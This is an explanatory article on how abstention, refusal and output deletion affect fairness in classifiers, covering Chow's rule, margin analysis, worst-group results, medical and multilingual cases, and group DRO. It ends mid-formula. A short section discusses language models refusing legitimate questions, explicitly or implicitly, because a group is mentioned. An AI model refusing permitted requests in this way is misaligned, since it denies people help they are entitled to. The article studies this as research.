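# When abstaining or deleting outputs makes a model less fair

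## What does it mean for a model to abstain or to have an output deleted?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a chest X-ray, one of a fixed set of labels. Engineers usually build one by machine learning, which means fitting a model to examples that people have already labelled. The model then gives every new input a label, whether or not the label is correct. Its mistakes often affect some groups more than others. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model that raises a lender's overall profit but denies loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect past discrimination in lending. A developer who cannot fix such a problem can still keep many of the errors from reaching anyone. The developer can have the model withhold an answer when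 it is unsure, have it refuse certain requests, or remove one of the labels it used to give. These measures make visible errors rarer, but it is harder to tell whether they make the system fairer.

A program that tags photographs abstains when it shows "unsure" for a dark, blurred picture of an animal that could be a wolf or a dog. It still tags clear pictures of both. If its engineers instead delete "wolf" from the list of tags, no picture can get that tag, including pictures of wolves that the program would have tagged correctly. Google deleted a tag in this way in 2015, after its Photos app had attached an offensive label to pictures of Black people.

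### A prediction, a confidence score and a threshold

In selective prediction, a model can abstain, meaning that it gives no answer on a particular input. Engineers also call this classification with a reject option. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, describe the standard form. For an input x, the model computes a label ŷ(x) and a number ĉ(x), its confidence in that label. If ĉ(x) reaches a threshold τ, the user sees the label; otherwise the model abstains. A common confidence score is the probability the model assigns to its top label, which Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, call the softmax response.

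Suppose a model must label 100 photographs and gets 80 right. Its full-coverage accuracy, which is its accuracy when it must answer every input, is 80 percent. The developers then set a threshold, and the model answers 70 of the photographs, 63 of them correctly, and abstains on the other 30. Its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, is 70 percent. Its selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right, is 90 percent. In symbols, coverage is P(ĉ(x) ≥ τ) and selective accuracy is P(ŷ(x) = y | ĉ(x) ≥ τ), where y is the true label.

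The rise from 80 to 90 percent came entirely from leaving out 30 photographs. This hides 13 of the 20 errors, so users see only 7, but it also hides 17 right answers. If the model had to label all 100 photographs, it would still get 20 wrong.

Whether a threshold removes an error depends on how confident the model was in it. Jones and colleagues use the margin, which is the confidence score counted as positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the predictions with margins nearest to zero, both right and wrong. An error made with near-total confidence has a large negative margin, so only the strictest thresholds remove it. Jones and colleagues found that when a group has many such errors, abstention can widen the gap in accuracy between that group and the rest.

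A model can be unreliable on an input because the input is ambiguous or because it is novel, a distinction that Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) draw in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. An input is ambiguous when the available information does not settle the label, or when the type of model is too simple to capture the true pattern. It is novel when it resembles nothing in the training data. The distinction matters for fairness because the remedies differ. Training on more similar examples may not help with a blurred photograph, but it can help a good deal with people whom the original data left out. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger than any in its training set. Abstaining is prudent here, but it is also a result of which patients the developers sampled.

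A developer can set the threshold anywhere, but a model that answers everything may be too inaccurate, and one that answers almost nothing is useless even though its answers are accurate. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe several ways of choosing a threshold between these extremes. A developer can fix the highest tolerable error rate among the answers and maximize coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate. Either target applies to the population as a whole, so a model can meet a 70 percent coverage target while answering far fewer than 70 percent of the inputs from some group. The remaining approach, which is the oldest, is to assign a penalty to each abstention.

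### Chow's rule

In 1957, C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the approach of assigning penalties to errors and rejections, for machines that read printed characters on cheques and other business documents. Chow gave a fuller account of the tradeoff between the two in 1970, while at IBM. Both papers are in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

Suppose a right answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of d, a number between 0 and 1. If the best label has probability p of being right, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is lower than the loss from abstaining only when 1 − p is less than d. Under Chow's rule, the model therefore abstains when p is below 1 − d.

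Suppose an error costs a bank $50 and a check by hand costs $10. Then d is 10/50, or 0.2, and the model should answer only when its best label has a probability of at least 0.8. At a probability of 0.7, an answer would cost $15 on average, more than the $10 for a check. Above the threshold, the exact probability doesn't affect the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), which also uses a cost of 0.2, gives the example of 0.88 and 0.96, which lead to the same decision. With only two labels, the best one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the model never abstains if d is greater than 0.5.

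A model that follows Chow's rule answers only when its chance of error is at most d, so on average no more than a fraction d of its answers will be wrong. This guarantee holds only if the probabilities are correct, and Chow acknowledged in 1970 that in most recognition tasks the designer does not fully know them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes using several thresholds related to the different labels.

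A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. It can be calibrated overall but not within a group. Suppose a model reports 85 percent confidence on 100 cases, 80 from group A and 20 from group B. It is right on 72 of the cases from A and 13 of those from B, so it is right 85 percent of the time overall but only 65 percent of the time within group B. With d at 0.2, the model answers all 100 cases. But answering a case from group B has an expected loss of 0.35, so if the rule had used the true 65 percent, the model would have abstained on all 20.

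The rule also assigns the same cost, d, to every abstention. Chow's 1957 paper allowed a different cost for rejecting each character, and the simple threshold appears only when all those costs are equal. Equal costs are reasonable for a cheque reader, because a rejected character goes to a second scan or a human inspector, and the delay matters no more for one smudged 7 than for another. But when a model declines to read a scan, a patient who will wait three months for a specialist is worse off than one who can see a specialist tomorrow, and a rule with one d treats them the same.

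### Abstention, deferral, refusal and output deletion

Suppression is a general term for abstention, refusal and output deletion, which differ in what triggers them and what the user receives.

A model abstains when it has low confidence about a particular input, and the user sees "unsure" or a blank. Formally, the developer has added an option to the set of possible outputs, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes as one additional label that means "rejected". Output deletion removes a label or a kind of answer from everything the system may return. The developer decides this in advance, so it applies regardless of the input or the model's confidence. The user gets the next label in the ranking, or no label. Either way, there may be no sign that anything is missing, whereas a user who sees "unsure" at least knows to look elsewhere.

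In deferral, the model abstains and passes the case to a human, whose decision the user receives. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) showed that ordinary selective prediction, which applies a constant penalty to each abstention, is equivalent to deferral only if the human's expected loss is the same on every case. Human experts' accuracy usually varies between cases. The paper gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model may be the better judge of those cases even when it is unsure. According to *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a model that defers mostly one kind of case may also change how well the human judges those cases.

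The term "refusal" applies to generative models, which write text or produce images on request. The model declines a request in words, usually for safety or policy reasons. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes refusals because the model lacks the knowledge or technical ability to do what the user asks from refusals because it should not do it. "Cannot" refusals over missing knowledge are closely related to abstention. "Should not" refusals differ because the model may be able to answer a question that its developers have trained it to turn down.

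Researchers do not always distinguish abstention from refusal. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query, whether because the question is unanswerable, the model's confidence is low or an answer would conflict with human values. Separating the two terms is more useful when fairness is at stake. If a model abstains too often on one group's questions, the cause may be what it learned about that group, whereas refusing them too often may result from a safety policy that reacts to the mention of the group, which better knowledge will not fix.

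Refusals can also be hard to recognise. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates explicit non-compliance, such as "I can't help with that", from implicit non-compliance, which the reader has to infer. For example, a person who asks for help with a quarrel might get only a remark about respecting everyone. A researcher who counts only explicit refusals would record this reply as an answer.

### What can differ between groups

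Averages don't show any of this. Suppose the 100 photographs in the earlier example are of 80 people in group A and 20 in group B, with one photograph each.

| | Cases | Right at full coverage | Answered after the threshold | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 68 (85%) | 60 (75%) | 56 (93%) |
| Group B | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | 7 (70%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 80 (80%) | 70 (70%) | 63 (90%) |

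Group B is the worst group, meaning the one with the lowest full-coverage accuracy. The threshold raises its selective accuracy from 60 to 70 percent and cuts the errors its members see from 8 to 3. But 30 percent of its answers are still wrong, more than four times group A's 7 percent. Group coverage, the share of a group's inputs that get an answer, now differs too. Half of group B's inputs go unanswered, compared with only a quarter of group A's.

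The table doesn't show what happens to the 30 people without an answer. If a competent person looks at their photographs within the hour, the abstentions may have done them little harm. Ruggieri and Pugnana point out that people whose cases a model rejects may face a delayed decision, or none. These outcomes can also differ by group, even when coverage is equal, for instance if one group's cases go to a busier office.

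Researchers call it a quality-of-service harm when a system works less well, or less often, for one group than for another. Group B suffered this harm before the threshold, when it got more errors, and still suffers it afterward, when it gets fewer and worse answers. A representational harm comes from depicting a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, and it can occur even if nobody is denied a loan or a diagnosis.

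Some researchers define the second category more broadly. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) uses five types of representational harm, including stereotyping, demeaning and erasing. Erasing means failing to recognise people or things that belong to a social group. Katzman and colleagues (2023) observe in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that removing the tags for a social group can stop a system from demeaning its members but can also erase the group from the system's descriptions. They suggest that the right choice depends partly on the use. A social media platform might remove such tags, while the developers of a tool for blind users might decide that erasing a group is worse than sometimes applying a tag wrongly.

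In the worked example, users no longer see 13 of the model's errors. Such errors may have been repaired, hidden or moved, and the fairness of suppression depends on which of these happened. Repairs would raise full-coverage accuracy, especially in group B, where it is 60 percent both before and after the threshold is applied. Hidden errors are ones the model would still make if it had to answer. Errors move when they or their consequences appear somewhere else, as when a patient has to wait, a doctor misreads the scan that the model skipped, or a person's photograph gets a different wrong tag. The number of visible errors can fall in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

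## Can abstaining more often lower accuracy for some groups?

When a model abstains on its least confident predictions, its remaining answers are usually more accurate, because confident predictions are usually more likely to be right. This was true for both groups in the earlier example of 100 photographs, but it isn't true for every group. If a model's confident predictions about a group are wrong more often than its less confident ones, a stricter threshold removes the more accurate predictions and lowers the group's accuracy. Overall accuracy can still rise if the group is small.

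In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the confidence score worked worst in the groups where the model was least accurate. If the score had worked equally well in every group, those groups would have gained the most accuracy from abstention, as the researchers explained on the Stanford AI Lab blog. Abstention raises average accuracy by removing a larger share of the errors than of the right answers, and errors are most common in the least accurate groups.

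### The margin distribution

The margins of all the predictions about a group, positive for right ones and negative for wrong ones, form its margin distribution. Let F(m) be the share of those margins that are at or below m. At a threshold t, the model gives two kinds of answer. The right ones have margins above t, and their share of all cases is 1 − F(t). The wrong ones have margins below −t, and their share is F(−t). The model abstains on everything in between. Its selective accuracy is therefore

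A(t) = (1 − F(t)) / (F(−t) + 1 − F(t)).

The denominator is the coverage. At t = 0 the model answers everything, and A(0) is the full-coverage accuracy.

Jones and colleagues measure confidence in this formula with a score based on the logarithm of the odds, instead of a probability between 0 and 1. With two labels, the score is 0 when the model assigns both labels equal probability, and it has no upper limit. Changing the scale doesn't affect accuracy at a given coverage, which depends only on how the score ranks the predictions.

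The formula also shows the effect of a small increase in the threshold. Let f be the density of the margins, which measures how concentrated they are near a given value. As t rises, the model drops its remaining errors at the proportional rate f(−t)/F(−t) and its remaining right answers at the rate f(t)/(1 − F(t)). Accuracy rises when the first rate is higher than the second and falls when it is lower.

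### A worked example with two groups

Suppose a model classifies 100,000 cases, 90,000 from group A and 10,000 from group B. The margins in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1.5 for group A and −0.25 for group B. The developers then raise the threshold from 0 to 1.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at threshold 0 | 83,987 | 4,013 | 88,000 |
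| Wrong at threshold 0 | 6,013 | 5,987 | 12,000 |
| **Accuracy at threshold 0** | 93.3% | 40.1% | 88.0% |
| Right at threshold 1 | 62,232 | 1,057 | 63,289 |
| Wrong at threshold 1 | 559 | 2,266 | 2,825 |
| **Accuracy at threshold 1** | 99.1% | 31.8% | 95.7% |
| Coverage at threshold 1 | 69.8% | 33.2% | 66.1% |

For group B, a margin of 1 is 1.25 standard deviations above the centre and a margin of −1 is 0.75 below it, so under a normal distribution 10.57 percent of the margins are above 1 and 22.66 percent are below −1. The formula gives 0.1057 / (0.2266 + 0.1057), or 31.8 percent. For group A, 69.15 percent of the margins are above 1 and only 0.62 percent are below −1, which gives 99.1 percent.

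The developers would see overall accuracy rise by almost 8 points and the number of errors fall by more than three quarters. But group B's accuracy falls by more than 8 points. The threshold removes 91 percent of group A's errors and 26 percent of its right answers, compared with 62 percent of the errors and 74 percent of the right answers in group B. Group B has a tenth of the cases, and its share of the errors rises from half to 80 percent.

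The reason is that the odds of a correct prediction change with confidence differently in the two groups. If margins are normal with centre μ and a standard deviation of 1, a prediction made with a confidence of exactly t has odds of e^(2μt) to 1 of being right. At zero confidence, the odds are even in both groups. In group A they rise to about 20 to 1 at a confidence of 1. In group B they fall to about 0.6 to 1 at a confidence of 1 and 0.37 to 1 at a confidence of 2, so predictions made with higher confidence are more likely to be wrong. If the developers raised the threshold to 2, overall accuracy would reach 98.5 percent, but group B's would drop to 23.4 percent, and only about 5 percent of its members would get an answer.

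At the stricter threshold, fewer members of group B get a wrong answer, 2,266 instead of 5,987. But the answers they do get are less likely to be right than before, even though the model's overall accuracy is higher.

On a task with two labels, a model can do worse than a coin toss for group B if it relies on a clue that points to the right label for most people but the wrong one for a few. The clue makes the model confident in both cases. Reversing the answers for group B would improve them, but the model's inputs don't include group membership, and reversing every answer would make the results for group A much worse.

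### When accuracy must rise or fall

Jones and colleagues proved a general rule (Proposition 1) for margin distributions that are symmetric around their mean and have a property they call left-log-concavity. This property means that the logarithm of F never curves upward to the left of the mean. The slope of that logarithm is f/F, the same proportional rate at which errors disappear as the threshold rises, so this rate never decreases as one moves left from the mean into the tail. Normal and uniform distributions have this property, as does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread, even when it has two separate humps.

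For such a distribution, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if the model gets at least half of the cases right at full coverage, and never raises it if the model gets fewer than half right.

The reason is easiest to see at high thresholds. Suppose the mean margin is 1.5 and the threshold is 3. The remaining right answers have margins above 3, at least 1.5 from the mean, while the remaining errors have margins below −3, at least 4.5 from it. The errors are further out in their tail, where raising the threshold slightly removes a larger share of the answers that remain, so it removes a larger share of the errors than of the right answers. If the mean is −1.5, the right answers are further out and disappear proportionally faster. Because the distribution is symmetric, the mean is above zero exactly when full-coverage accuracy is above one half.

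Proposition 1 applies to groups A and B separately. It doesn't apply to the two groups combined, because their margins together aren't symmetric, although overall accuracy did rise in the example.

Without left-log-concavity, a group can start with accuracy well above one half and still lose accuracy as the model abstains more. The Cauchy distribution, for example, is symmetric and bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has much heavier tails. If a group's margins follow a Cauchy distribution centred at 1.5 with a scale of 1, full-coverage accuracy is 81 percent. It rises to 84 percent at a threshold of 1, then falls to 80 percent at 2 and 73 percent at 3. It falls because so many of the model's errors are extremely confident that raising the threshold further removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

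Jones and colleagues could extend the rule to only some skewed distributions. If accuracy rises with the threshold for a symmetric distribution, it also rises for a version skewed to the right, towards confident correct answers. If accuracy falls for the symmetric distribution, it also falls for a version skewed to the left. They have no result for groups where the model gets more than half of the cases right but the margins are skewed to the left. Two of the worst groups in their experiments were like this, and in both, accuracy first rose and then fell as coverage decreased. They left open what determines this turning point.

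### Experiments on five datasets

Jones and colleagues chose five datasets that contain a spurious clue, a feature that often accompanies a label in the training data without determining it. They formed one group for each combination of label and clue. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the labels are blond and not blond and the clue is gender, so there are four groups. MultiNLI has three labels and a clue with two values, so it has six groups.

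| Dataset | Task | Spurious clue | Usual worst group | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person blond? | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Water or land in the background | Waterbirds on land | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lung? | A support device, such as a chest tube | Patients with fluid but no device | Mixed |
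| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | A mention of Christian identity | Toxic comments with such a mention | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Words such as "never" and "nobody" | "Neither" pairs with such words | Rises slowly |

The groups with the lowest accuracy are often tiny. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples in CelebA, and waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds. The researchers trained standard neural networks to minimize average error, without giving them group labels. Relying on a clue that fails in about 1 percent of cases adds little to the average error.

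They used two measures of confidence, the softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network ten times with randomly chosen parts switched off. If the probability of the chosen label hardly changes between runs, confidence is high. The two measures gave similar results, with dropout slightly worse. On Waterbirds, for instance, the worst group's accuracy fell more noticeably with dropout.

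Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell, but the worst group's accuracy declined on CelebA. The model got fewer than half of this group right at full coverage, as Proposition 1 would suggest. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, it never gained more than 10 points on these three datasets until coverage was so low that the estimates became unreliable.

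On MultiNLI, the worst group's accuracy improved steadily, but other groups improved faster. As average coverage fell from 100 to 50 percent, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent for the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent for the next-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 points. Abstention cut the next-worst group's error rate by more than three quarters, but the worst group's by less than a third.

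Differences in margins account for these results. On every dataset, the worst group's margins were lower than average, and the group had a disproportionate number of high-confidence errors, which are the last errors removed as the confidence threshold rises.

### Confident errors in medical models

In the chest X-ray dataset, the worst group can be patients who have a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, but no chest tube. Doctors often drain the fluid through a tube, so X-rays with an effusion often show one, and a model can learn to look for it. The model then does well on patients who already have a tube but fails on patients who have fluid and no tube. Many of these patients have had no treatment and perhaps no diagnosis, and they would benefit most from a correct reading.

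Everyone in this group has an effusion, so every error is a missed diagnosis. Jones and colleagues found that abstention did not appreciably improve accuracy for these patients, because the model often classified them as healthy with high confidence. If doctors review only the X-rays on which a model abstains, they won't see those mistakes. The size of the effect in this experiment isn't an estimate for a real hospital, because the researchers selected the training data so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90 percent of examples, which made the clue stronger than in the original collection.

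More recent work has found similar failures in data that nobody had altered to strengthen a clue. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested five models that use health records, chest X-rays or both to predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. They measured how well each model ranked patients with a condition above patients without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.739 on all patients, but 0.705 when it could abstain, averaged over many abstention thresholds. The other four models also did worse with abstention.

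Lechuga López and colleagues traced the decline to confident but wrong predictions, particularly for conditions that were rare in the data. The usual measure of calibration hid the problem because it averages over all predictions. When they retrained the best model to give more weight to patients with rare conditions, abstention improved its score instead of lowering it. The study groups patients by condition and measures a ranking score, so its result doesn't directly repeat the fall in accuracy on CelebA. But it does show that abstention can make a medical model's output less reliable even on average.

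An abstention threshold can also work well overall and still miss the errors that matter most. In *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained models to recognise malignant skin lesions. When their best-calibrated model abstained on the least certain fifth of cases, its error rate dropped from 7.4 to 2.5 percent. The researchers then sorted the images by how many of the models misclassified them. Uncertainty generally rose with that number, but it dipped for the images that nearly all the models got wrong. The models were confidently wrong on these images, so they would not abstain on them.

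They also noticed that almost all the non-malignant images the models were most certain about showed a marker that a clinician had placed to measure the lesion. The models may have learned a spurious link between the marker and harmless lesions, although the researchers did not measure this effect. Clinicians measure lesions that seem worth watching, so relying on the marker could lead to missed cancers.

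It is unknown whether these confident errors are more common on darker skin. Koole and colleagues used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (the lightest skin) to type VI (the darkest). Their test set had only three to six malignant cases for types IV and V, and effectively none for type VI. The models were less uncertain about darker skin, which the researchers attribute to the near-absence of malignant cases.

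### The group-agnostic reference

The worst group's accuracy can rise even when abstention treats the group unfairly, as happens on MultiNLI. Jones and colleagues therefore compare each model with a group-agnostic reference, a hypothetical model that abstains without favouring any group. They count the real model's right and wrong answers at a given threshold, then randomly draw the same number of each from the right and wrong answers it gives at full coverage. The reference has the same overall accuracy and coverage as the real model, so the two can differ only in how their right and wrong answers are divided between groups.

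In the example with groups A and B, the threshold of 1 keeps 63,289 of the 88,000 right answers (71.9 percent) and 2,825 of the 12,000 errors (23.5 percent). The reference keeps the same percentages in each group. For group B, that means about 2,886 right answers and 1,410 errors, an accuracy of 67.2 percent.

| | Full coverage | Group-agnostic reference | Real model at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
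| Group A's accuracy | 93.3% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Group B's accuracy | 40.1% | 67.2% | 31.8% |
| Gap | 53.2 points | 30.5 points | 67.3 points |

The reference, which abstains without favouring either group, would have raised group B's accuracy by 27 points and narrowed the gap, but the real model widened it. Since the totals are identical, group A gains what group B loses relative to the reference. The real model keeps 74 percent of group A's right answers and 9 percent of its errors, compared with 26 percent of group B's right answers and 38 percent of its errors. When the worst group falls short of the reference, the confidence score is separating right from wrong answers better for the people on whom the model was already more accurate.

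The comparison can reveal a problem even when accuracy improves for every group. In the earlier example of 100 photographs, group B's accuracy rose from 60 to 70 percent, but the reference would have raised it to 77 percent.

On all five datasets, the worst group fell substantially short of the reference with either measure of confidence. Jones and colleagues also constructed a more generous "Robin Hood" reference, which keeps right answers from the worst group first and errors from the best group first. The real models were even further from that one. Neither reference is usable in practice, because both require knowing in advance which predictions are right.

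The group-agnostic reference is a modest standard. In the example, it leaves a gap of 30 points between the groups. It also answers 69 percent of the time for group A but only 43 percent for group B, because it drops most errors and group B has more of them. Standard models still did not meet this standard. Models trained with group DRO, which aims to make the worst group as accurate as possible at full coverage, came much closer.

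### Newer vision models

The models in those experiments had learned their clues from the datasets. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested whether abstention has similar effects in general-purpose models with no further training. They used three vision-language models, including OpenAI's CLIP. These models classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird". The main confidence score was the difference between the model's scores for its two highest-scoring labels.

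Their results on Waterbirds can be used to test the one-half rule, because the researchers described the birds to the models in two ways. The models did fairly well when the researchers gave them the names of 200 species and then sorted those species into waterbirds and landbirds. When given only the words "waterbird" and "landbird", the models got more than half of the answers wrong in at least one group. The table shows the highest error rate in any group as the researchers lowered their target coverage.

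| Model | Description | 90% coverage | 80% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | Species names | 30.6% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP | Species names | 30.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| SigLIP | Species names | 6.7% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP | Two words | 57.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP | Two words | 73.0% | 76.7% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP | Two words | 51.2% | 52.3% | 52.7% |

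Abstention lowered the highest error rate in all three cases where that rate was below one half, and raised it in all three where it was above one half. The increase for SigLIP is small, but it is in the direction expected from Proposition 1.

The effect also depends on the confidence score. When Sahoo and colleagues used the raw score of the best label instead, the highest error rate with the two-word descriptions fell slightly as coverage fell, even where it was above one half. This is consistent with Proposition 1, because the margins aren't guaranteed to be symmetric under that score. However, the raw score gave a higher overall error rate at 70 percent coverage.

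The comparison with the group-agnostic reference gave similar results. When confidence was measured by the difference between the scores of the two best labels, the worst group did clearly worse than the reference in five of the six combinations of model and description. For OpenAI's CLIP with species names, the worst group's error rate was 28.1 percent, compared with 22.7 percent for the reference. To find out why, the researchers pasted the same birds onto different backgrounds. With species names, switching between land and water changed the confidence score about 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type, so a high score partly reflects whether the background suits the bird.

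This failure did not appear on a second dataset, NICO++, which has 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light. No setting fell clearly short of the reference, and with OpenAI's CLIP the highest error rate in any setting dropped from 18.0 to 6.6 percent as target coverage fell from 90 to 70 percent. A likely reason is that each NICO++ group is a whole setting with many kinds of object, whereas two of the four Waterbirds groups contain only birds whose background suggests the wrong label. The groups in both datasets are kinds of picture, so neither result measures how these models perform on different groups of people.

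### Languages a model knows less well

For language models, the groups can be speakers of different languages. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, asked seven models the same multiple-choice exam questions in English and in 16 African languages. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82 percent of the time in English, but only 60 percent of the time in the African languages. With an uninformative confidence score, the figure would be 50 percent.

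The models often answered fewer than half the questions correctly in the African languages. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the largest, got 39 percent right, compared with 82 percent in English. Right answers still tended to have somewhat higher confidence than wrong ones, although the one-half rule might suggest that abstention would lower accuracy here. These questions have four options, so a model can miss more than half of them just by guessing, without a misleading clue that makes it confident in the wrong answer. The result resembles the slow improvement on MultiNLI more than the decline on CelebA.

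Even when abstaining more often raises accuracy, the gain can be so slow that abstention is nearly useless. Grimbly calculated that models could answer an average of only 7.6 percent of African-language questions if they had to keep their error rate as low as in English. They could have answered 50.8 percent if their confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. Correcting the stated probabilities in each language made them much better calibrated but barely changed the share of questions the models could answer, because it did not change the ranking of the answers.

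This may happen because the questions are harder for the models in these languages, not because confidence works differently in them. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the models' confidence was hardly better than chance, at 54 percent. When Grimbly compared questions that were equally difficult in English, most of the gap between the languages remained, but the models were also still less accurate in the African languages. The data therefore can't separate the two explanations, though the effect on speakers of these languages is the same either way.

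Accuracy among the answers a model gives doesn't always suffer. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent voice assistant requests in 51 languages to commercial models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, no more than 8.2 percent of the answers were wrong in any language. The disadvantage was mainly in coverage, with OpenAI's model answering 59 percent of the English requests and 27 percent of the Javanese ones. But when the task was to judge how two sentences relate, the error rate among the answers reached 29 percent in Urdu.

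## What makes abstention help every group?

With standard models, the worst group usually does worse than it would under the group-agnostic reference, a hypothetical rule that keeps the same share of right answers and the same share of errors in every group. Jones and colleagues proved that this shortfall is hard to avoid when a model starts out much less accurate for one group than for the others. Several methods do better, and all of them change the model or its confidence score before anyone sets a threshold. Some make accuracy more equal across groups when the model answers everything. Others try to ensure that a given level of confidence means the same thing in every group.

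### Why a large gap is hard to overcome

When the threshold rises slightly above zero, the model drops about as many right predictions as wrong ones. The number dropped from a group depends on f(0), the density of the group's margins at zero. Dropping ten errors removes 20% of the errors in a group with 50, but only 2% in a group with 500. An accurate group can therefore improve quickly even if few of its margins are near zero, while an inaccurate group needs many.

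Proposition 3 of Jones and colleagues puts this in a formula. It applies when the worst group and everyone else both have a full-coverage accuracy, A(0), above one half. If the worst group does at least as well as the reference at every threshold, then

f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ (1 − A_others(0)) / (1 − A_worst(0)).

The right-hand side is the ratio of the two error rates. If the model is wrong on 5 percent of the others and 25 percent of the worst group, the ratio is 0.2, so the worst group's margins must be at least five times as dense at zero as the others'. A larger gap in accuracy makes the requirement stricter.

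Suppose group A again has 90,000 cases with normally distributed margins centred at 1.5, and a new group C has 10,000 cases with normally distributed margins centred at 0.5. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on 93.3 percent of group A and 69.1 percent of group C. The margin densities at zero are 0.130 for group A and 0.352 for group C, a ratio of 0.37, but the ratio of their error rates is only 0.22, so group C's accuracy rises less than it would under the reference. At a threshold of 1, it is 82.2 percent, compared with 92.3 percent under the reference.

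The margins of groups A and C have the same shape and differ only in their centre. Jones and colleagues proved that if such margins follow a normal distribution, or one of a similar shape, the worst group can't beat the reference at any threshold (Proposition 4). Their chest X-ray data roughly fit this description. If the spreads also differ, the worst group can match the reference at every threshold only if its margins are less spread out than everyone else's (Corollary 1). On Waterbirds, the worst group's margins were more spread out.

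Even a narrow spread may not be enough for a group to match the reference. If group C kept its accuracy of 69.1 percent but had a standard deviation of 0.5, it would satisfy the inequality, but its accuracy at a threshold of 1 would be 91.5 percent, below the reference's 95.8 percent. Jones and colleagues also simulated pairs of equally large groups with normal margins, varying the centre and spread of the less accurate group. That group did better than the reference in some cases, notably when its spread was small, but worse in most.

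### Training for the worst group

One response is to reduce the gap at full coverage and add abstention afterward. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, does this by changing what training minimizes. Standard training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Group DRO calculates the average loss separately for each group and minimizes the largest of these averages:

minimize over θ: max over g of E[ℓ(θ; (x, y)) | g],

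where θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ for the loss on an example and g for the group. Suppose the average loss is 0.1 in a group with 99 percent of the examples and 2.0 in a group with the other 1 percent. The overall average is 0.119, and halving the small group's loss would lower it only to 0.109. Under group DRO, the quantity to minimize is 2.0, and halving the small group's loss halves it.

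Jones and colleagues trained group DRO models on the same five datasets and then let them abstain in the usual way. The gaps at full coverage were much smaller than with standard training. As coverage fell, the worst group's accuracy now rose consistently on all five datasets, at about the same rate as the reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

Equal accuracy at full coverage doesn't guarantee that abstention helps every group, because the model may still be more confident in its errors on one group than on another. In practice, though, group DRO also made the worst group's margins much more similar to the average. The researchers observed this but did not prove that it must occur.

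There were a few exceptions. On MultiNLI, accuracy dropped in two groups when average coverage was around 20 percent. The model was then answering fewer than 1 percent of the cases in those groups, so the estimates were noisy. The researchers inspected the 20 examples from these groups with the highest confidence and found that 17 had the wrong label in the dataset. Some of the "confident errors" that remain at strict thresholds may therefore be labelling mistakes.

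The main limitation of group DRO is that it needs a group label for every training example. The finished model doesn't need these labels, but a developer who lacks them during training, or who chooses the wrong groups, can't use the method to protect the people for whom the model works poorly.

### Scores with the same meaning in every group

Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, concentrated on the confidence score instead. A model meets the sufficiency criterion if, once its score for a person is known, the person's group gives no further information about the true label. The criterion can apply either to the score or to the features, the internal description of the input from which the model computes the score. Writing Φ(x) for the features, D for the group and Y for a label of 0 or 1, sufficiency requires that

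P(Y = 1 | Φ(x), D = a) = P(Y = 1 | Φ(x), D = b)

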